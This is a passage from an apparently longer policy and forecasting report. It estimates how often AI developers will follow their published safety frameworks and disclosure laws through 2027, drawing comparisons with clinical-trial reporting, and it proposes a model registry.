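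The evidence suggests that compliance depends strongly on the company. Experience strongly predicted which trial sponsors reported on time, and most of the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline still had no framework at the end of 2025. But a company's compliance can vary, since Google has published many model cards and still released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Forecasts should therefore soon give a company's own history more weight than any industry average. That average can be high even if a few companies almost never comply.

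### Learning from three disputed releases

A forecaster also needs a rule for how much to change an estimate when new cases arrive. One simple method treats the starting estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. A starting estimate of 70% worth ten observations counts as seven successes and three failures. After n new releases, of which k comply, the estimate becomes

(7 + k) / (10 + n).

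The three OpenAI releases that the Midas Project disputed, as Forlini reported in September 2026, make a useful test.

| Reading of the three releases | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project is right, so none complied | 7 / 13 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI is right, so all three complied | 10 / 13 | 0.77 |

The same three releases therefore raise or lower the estimate depending on how one reads OpenAI's text, which accounts for the entire 23-point difference. Auditors of the trial record may need to find out whether the law covered a trial, but they seldom have to argue about what "within one year" means.

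The calculation probably overstates what can be learned, because OpenAI seems to have made one decision about its reports and applied it three times. Counted as one observation, the three releases give 7/11, or 0.64, on the Midas Project's reading and 8/11, or 0.73, on OpenAI's. I would give each side about an even chance on the narrower question, because the framework's wording is loose on tiers but firmer on publishing details of an assessment for loss of control. The average of the two estimates is a little under 0.7, close to the starting estimate.

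The weight of ten is also a choice. Auditors can count tens of thousands of trials, which would justify a much heavier weight if AI developers were trial sponsors. Because they are not, a forecaster should let a dozen or so AI releases outweigh the trial record. If the starting estimate were worth 100 observations, the two readings would give 0.68 and 0.71, and no realistic number of releases by the end of 2027 would change the estimate much.

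### Estimates to the end of 2027

The ranges below are this reference's estimates, not the result of a formula. They start from the trial figures, adjust for the differences above, and assume the state laws stay in force. The rows on reports and safeguards describe a typical major release in 2027 by a developer that SB 53 classifies as large. The two rows on penalties cover the whole industry.

| Event by December 31, 2027 | Estimate | What would settle it |
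|---|---|---|
| A large developer has a framework on its website | 92–98% | The company's website, and figures on its revenue and computing power that show whether the law covers it |
| A major release comes with a safety report the same day | 85–95% | The release date and an archived copy of the report |
| The report gives test results for every risk that the framework says the company will test for | 50–70% | A comparison of the two documents |
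| The safeguards that the text in force required were in place at release | 70–90% | Dated internal records, read by someone outside the company |
| A reviewer with inside access publishes a finding on whether those safeguards were in place | 5–15% | A published review that names the model and the rule |
| Some developer pays a penalty under a state frontier AI law | 4–10% | A court judgment or a settlement that cites the statute |
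| Some developer pays under any law because it broke or misstated a safety promise | 15–30% | The same, including a result in California's suit against OpenAI |

The estimate for same-day reports is much higher than any on-time rate for trials. SB 53 requires a report before or when a frontier model is deployed, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so a company can no longer deploy a model and say that its report will come later. Few companies have to publish these reports, and journalists look for them. If a court or Congress displaced the state laws, I would lower this range to 70–85%. Most leading companies would probably keep publishing them, because they did so before any law required it.

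I give completeness a lower range because developers decide how much detail to include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model can help make chemical or biological weapons. Under their checklist, a report should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how hard the testers tried to draw it out, how uncertain the scores are, and how long the company took to interpret them before release. They write that model reports often omit basic details of method. A report could pass the test in the table, which only requires a result for each risk, and still fail most of the checklist. If the table required reports to meet the whole standard, my range would be well under 30%.

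The range for safeguards is based on the text in force at release. If I used the first version each company published instead, I would put it at 40–65%, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened rules before they would have had to apply them. I expect to learn least about this row, since the evidence is mostly private.

Outsiders rarely confirm that a company followed its own framework for a given release, but I would put the chance at 60–80% that some reviewer publishes a finding on whether a company did so by the end of 2027. METR's new access to Anthropic could produce one. Illinois will require yearly audits starting the day after this forecast period ends. Auditors must be independent, evaluate whether a developer substantially complies with the Act, and produce a summary and a redacted report that the public can read, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial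 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A forecast for 2029 should therefore be much higher.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the rate of an event that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For the FDA's 19 years without a registry fine, it gives 1/21, or about 5% a year. For the nine years since the Final Rule took effect, it gives 1/11, or about 9%. California's attorney general has been quicker to sue than the FDA, which is a reason for a higher figure. There are also reasons for a lower one, because he based his complaint against OpenAI on California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and a state would have to investigate, file and win or settle within 13 months. These considerations roughly cancel out. The possibility of a settlement in the existing lawsuit is the main reason for the higher range in the last row.

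Multiplying the middle values of the first four ranges gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.41 as the chance that a developer does everything it promised for a given release. Multiplying that by the 0.10 chance of outside confirmation gives about 0.04. Both figures assume the events are independent. If the same diligent companies do everything well, the first could be as high as 0.60, the lowest of the four values, and the second as high as 0.10. The forecast is therefore that developers honor the promise in roughly 40 to 60% of releases, and that they honor it and outsiders confirm it in 4 to 10%.

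### Comparison with published forecasts

Forecasting sites have questions about related events, but not about whether companies will follow their frameworks. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) is a Metaculus question about outside tests of dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, the 49 people who had answered put the chance of at least one untested release at 60%. Because one such release is enough, the forecast is compatible with more than 90% of models getting an outside test. If there are ten frontier releases in 2029, and each independently has a 9% chance of going untested, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. An outside test of a model is also easier to arrange than an outside check on whether the company kept its promises.

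The same site gave a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier releases before 2028, and a 25% chance that a federal law or order would mandate safety checks before January 20, 2029. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 26% chance in May 2026 of a new federal requirement by the end of that year. The veto forecast is the most relevant, because a veto would give developers something to lose, as drug approval does for sponsors. I see no reason to adjust the 10% much.

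The state laws could also fail in court. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of SB 53 by that date. In February 2026 the crowd put the chance at 72%, up 13 points in a month, after the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. In November Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, so the law as a whole evidently survived past the deadline. This miss is a reason not to rely heavily on the threat of an injunction, though it doesn't show that the crowd was wrong to worry, since forecasts at 72% should miss more than a quarter of the time. A little more evidence comes from a separate California law on disclosing training data, which a federal district court refused to block at xAI's request. Law360's *Calif.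 Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the dispute has reached the Ninth Circuit.

### Which enforcement tools should transfer

Reminders should help AI companies a little, but only with commitments that have deadlines. In the Paris experiment, reminders raised the share of overdue trials with results by ten percentage points in six months. The effect should be smaller for AI companies, because a company with a legal department and journalists watching it is less likely to have forgotten a deadline than a professor whose grant has run out.

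Formal letters from an authority look much more promising. More than 90% of recipients posted their results after a Pre-Notice, although the FDA had never fined anyone. The attorney general could write to the handful of large developers after every release and ask where to find each item their framework promises. In the September dispute, a letter asking OpenAI to point to its loss-of-control assessment would have cost the state almost nothing. The FDA's letters worked partly because sponsors owed something specific, so a letter to an AI company would get a useful answer only where its framework is clear.

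Refusing entry to a market, as the medical journals did, is harder to copy. Cloud platforms, large customers or government buyers could do this for AI by refusing any model without a complete report. They would be tempted to make exceptions, as the journal editors were, since a customer that wants the strongest model may not wait for the report.

Fines under the frontier AI laws will probably have little effect by themselves. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, about 1/730,000 of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites for OpenAI. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the higher figure would hardly have mattered either. A finding that a company broke the law could still hurt its reputation with customers and investors. The orders and repayment of profits that California seeks from OpenAI under other statutes are a stronger threat,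 as are European fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

Whistleblowers matter more for AI than they did for trials because only insiders can see a missing safeguard. Anyone can see that a trial's results are missing, which is why fewer than 5% of the FDA's Pre-Notices came from inspections or complaints. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, who may report to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, and employees who win a retaliation case can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, according to the Assembly analysis, which leaves a gap if contractors do the testing.

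Companies may also confirm incidents themselves when a regulator is ready to receive the report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, while California officials concluded that their law did not require a report. An incident report gives investigators a date and an event to check against the company's framework, though it doesn't show that the company followed the framework.

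### Registries for AI models

Several writers have proposed a public register of AI models. The most detailed proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024), calls for national governments to keep a database of the most capable models. Developers would enter each of these models before deploying it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, training data, computing power, security, intended uses, monitoring after release, and the results of whatever evaluations the developer had run. The register would not require particular tests or a license, because McKernon and colleagues thought testing methods were still too immature to standardize.

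Their plan relies mainly on buyers for enforcement. Businesses that use a model would have to check that its developer had registered it, much as US employers check that new workers may legally work, and would be fined for using an unregistered one. Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of annual turnover. Most of the information would stay confidential, but the public could search a list of registered models. Like the journal editors' rule, the plan makes registration a condition of reaching a market, and it avoids SB 53's problem of a fine too small to matter.

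In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill spends one page proposing an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov." Organizations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release, possibly through small pilots or simulations. High-risk systems would have to meet set safety and trust thresholds before deployment. This requirement makes the proposal closer to the FDA's approval process than to ClinicalTrials.gov, which has never decided which drugs doctors may use. Hill doesn't explain on that page who would set the thresholds or punish a developer that ignored them, and psychological and societal effects are harder to define than a trial outcome.

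McKernon and colleagues propose registering models just before deployment, which is too late because the developer already knows its test results by then. It is like registering a clinical trial after it has finished. Readers could learn from the entry what the developer did, but not whether it had changed its standards to suit the results.

A better register would open an entry when the developer begins to test a model for dangerous abilities, or earlier. It would need only a few fixed fields:

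- the version of the framework in force, with a copy that the government keeps;
- each test the developer plans, and the result that would trigger a safeguard;
- the dates on which testing begins, the company first uses the model internally, and it releases the model to the public;
- a link to the finished report, and the reason for any change to the plan.

McCaslin and colleagues already ask for two of these. Their checklist includes what result would count against a developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered that result in advance. They cite trial reporting guidelines and preregistration in the social sciences as precedents.

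Developers could fairly object that an open entry would reveal to rivals which models are in training. The government could store each entry under seal with a reliable timestamp and publish it when the model is released, or after a fixed period if the model stays inside the company. The law already allows temporary secrecy for clinical trials, whose sponsors can delay their results for up to two years under a certification. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for dangerous technical details, in which the developer shows them to an independent party and publishes that party's statement in the report.

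Officials would need the power to reject blank or vague entries, which drug companies submitted to the trial registry in large numbers in 2005. Deciding which models the law covers should take far less time than HHS spent deciding which trials were covered, because SB 53 already sets a threshold for computing power. Officials would also have much less to process, since there are about a dozen developers rather than thousands.

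Illinois has taken a small step in this direction. Large developers there must file disclosure statements with the state and publish frameworks and reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If the state published the statements in a standard format and kept every version, outsiders would have a rough list of developers and their obligations.

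With a full register, researchers could work out for the first time what share of AI releases came with a report on time, and a program could do the count, as the Oxford team's does for trials. I expect same-day reporting would rise a few points and completeness by more, perhaps 10 to 20 points, because blank fields are easy to see. Registration would do much less for safeguards, because a dated plan can show that a company promised a safeguard, but someone would still have to inspect the company to check that it is in place.
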